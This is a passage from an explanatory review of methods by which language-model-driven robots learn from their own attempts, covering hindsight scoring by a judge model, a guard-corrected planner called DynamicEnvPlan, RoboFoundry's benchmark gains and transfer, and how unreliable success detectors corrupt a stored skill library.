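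Suppose the robot puts a small box in the largest compartment of a cupboard. This looks fine, so it might score 90 at first. Later the robot finds that a big pot has nowhere to go, and the judge lowers the score to 20. The method converts a score s into a reward r and trains the first copy to minimise a loss:

r = 2s/100 − 1

loss = −r × log p(action)

A score of 20 gives r = −0.6, so training makes the action less likely. The original score of 90 would have given r = 0.8 and made it more likely.

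On long household tasks in simulation, the method succeeded 33.65% of the time, compared with 11.20% for the next best method and 9.92% for Reflexion. Success fell to 11.45% without scoring actions beforehand and to 12.52% without learning afterwards. Training only the predictor gave 22.18%, while training only the copy that proposes actions gave 12.20%, so better judgement about which action to choose evidently helped more than better proposals. When the system trained on immediate assessments instead of those made in hindsight, it succeeded only 15.6% of the time and needed about four times as much computation.

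The method never trains the judge, so if the judge consistently gets something wrong, such as whether a glass is stable on a shelf, training will pass that error to the other two copies. To limit damage to what the model has already learned, the method also trains the predictor to keep its existing answers for a sample of actions the robot hasn't tried.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Supervision*, collect failures first and train afterwards. Their system, DynamicEnvPlan, runs household tasks in a simulator and interferes with them, for example by closing a cabinet that the planner last saw open or by making a grasp fail. A second language model, the guard, has access to the simulator's true state and either approves each action the planner proposes or replaces it with a better one. The approved and corrected actions become training data for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model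 that then works without the guard.

The small model is trained in two stages. It first learns from examples of GPT-5.4 planning the tasks. It then plans under interference while the guard corrects it, much as the expert corrects the learner in DAgger. The model completed 7 of 21 held-out tasks before training, 10 after the first stage and 16 after both. Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model, also completed 16.

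More training alone doesn't explain this. In a comparison with equal amounts of data and training, success was 33% with ordinary runs, 43% with interference but no guard, and 76% with both. The model gained a little from seeing failures and much more from also seeing how to recover from them. Even after training, it completed none of the test tasks without a record of its last five steps in the current run.

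### New tasks or more practice on the old ones?

RoboFoundry's main scores include the episodes it learned from, so they partly reflect practice on the test episodes. On one group of 50 tasks about spatial relations, GPT-5.5 rose from 32% to 100%, and two smaller models rose from about 35% to 94%. GPT-6 Astra rose only from 38% to 42%. These results suggest that some models found one rule that solved most of the tasks, and that Astra missed it.

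Liang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on tasks they had kept out of the learning process. In the environment that contains the spatial tasks, it succeeded on 74% of 50 of them. In that environment, GPT-5.5 alone had scored 64.0%, and it had scored 88.7% in the main test. If the 50 tasks are typical, about 10 of the 25 points gained in the main test carried over to new tasks. With so few tasks, that estimate could easily be off by several points.

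For DynamicEnvPlan, the results depend on what is new. These counts combine the validation and test tasks:

| What the model hadn't seen in training | Before training | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this pairing of task and scene | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| The scene | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| The kind of task | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Both | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

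Practice at recovering from interference helped most with new kinds of task in familiar scenes. It made no difference on the seven tasks in new scenes, but seven are too few to rule out a benefit. The test used the same kinds of interference as training, so a planner that has learned to reopen a closed cabinet still may not be able to handle a spill.

Hong and colleagues' method learns within a single long task, so its results mainly show that learning from an early mistake can improve later steps of the same task. The method does work in unfamiliar places. It completed 19.5% of preparation tasks in photorealistic simulated homes that were not part of its training, compared with 7.32% for the best alternative. On a real robot arm, with no extra training for the move from simulation, it fitted 40.6% of objects into a cupboard but put only 13.4% in the right compartment. With neither the scoring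 nor the learning, the arm fitted 13.1% into the cupboard.

RoboFoundry includes a small test, on a physical robot, of whether a lesson carries over. After learning to fold a blue towel, the robot folded green and pink towels more than 80% of the time without further changes, while π0.5 alone succeeded less than 20% of the time. This result shows transfer only from one towel to another.

### Where does the success signal come from?

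Learning from an attempt requires knowing how it went, and simulators make this easy. ALFWorld reports when a task is complete. Minecraft gives Voyager an exact list of the player's inventory. DynamicEnvPlan's guard can look up whether the oven is on, and the simulator sends the planner a report on each action even after training.

Some of RoboFoundry's improvements mainly pass on such information. In one task, a robot had to move butter and then cream cheese to another plate. The model changed the prompt code to read the simulator's record of completed stages, so that the robot's instructions named the next unfinished stage. Success rose from 40% to 70% in ten episodes. A real kitchen has no such record, but another of RoboFoundry's rules would work anywhere, because it tells the model that attempting a command isn't evidence that the command worked.

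A physical robot has to rely on a success detector, and a wrong signal does more harm when the system stores the result. Suppose 20% of a robot's new programs always work and the other 80% never do. Its detector is right 77% of the time about both, which is roughly what the best general model achieved in FailBench. If the robot saves every program that passes one check, the share of faulty programs in its library will be

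(0.8 × 0.23) / (0.8 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.77) = 54%

Requiring two successes in a row reduces this to 26%, and requiring three reduces it to 10%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a detector that misreads a scene once will probably misread it again. The robot should therefore also try the program on different objects.

Repeated checks need repeated attempts, which are much harder to run outside a game. For example, a robot practising folding a towel needs someone to unfold it before each new attempt.
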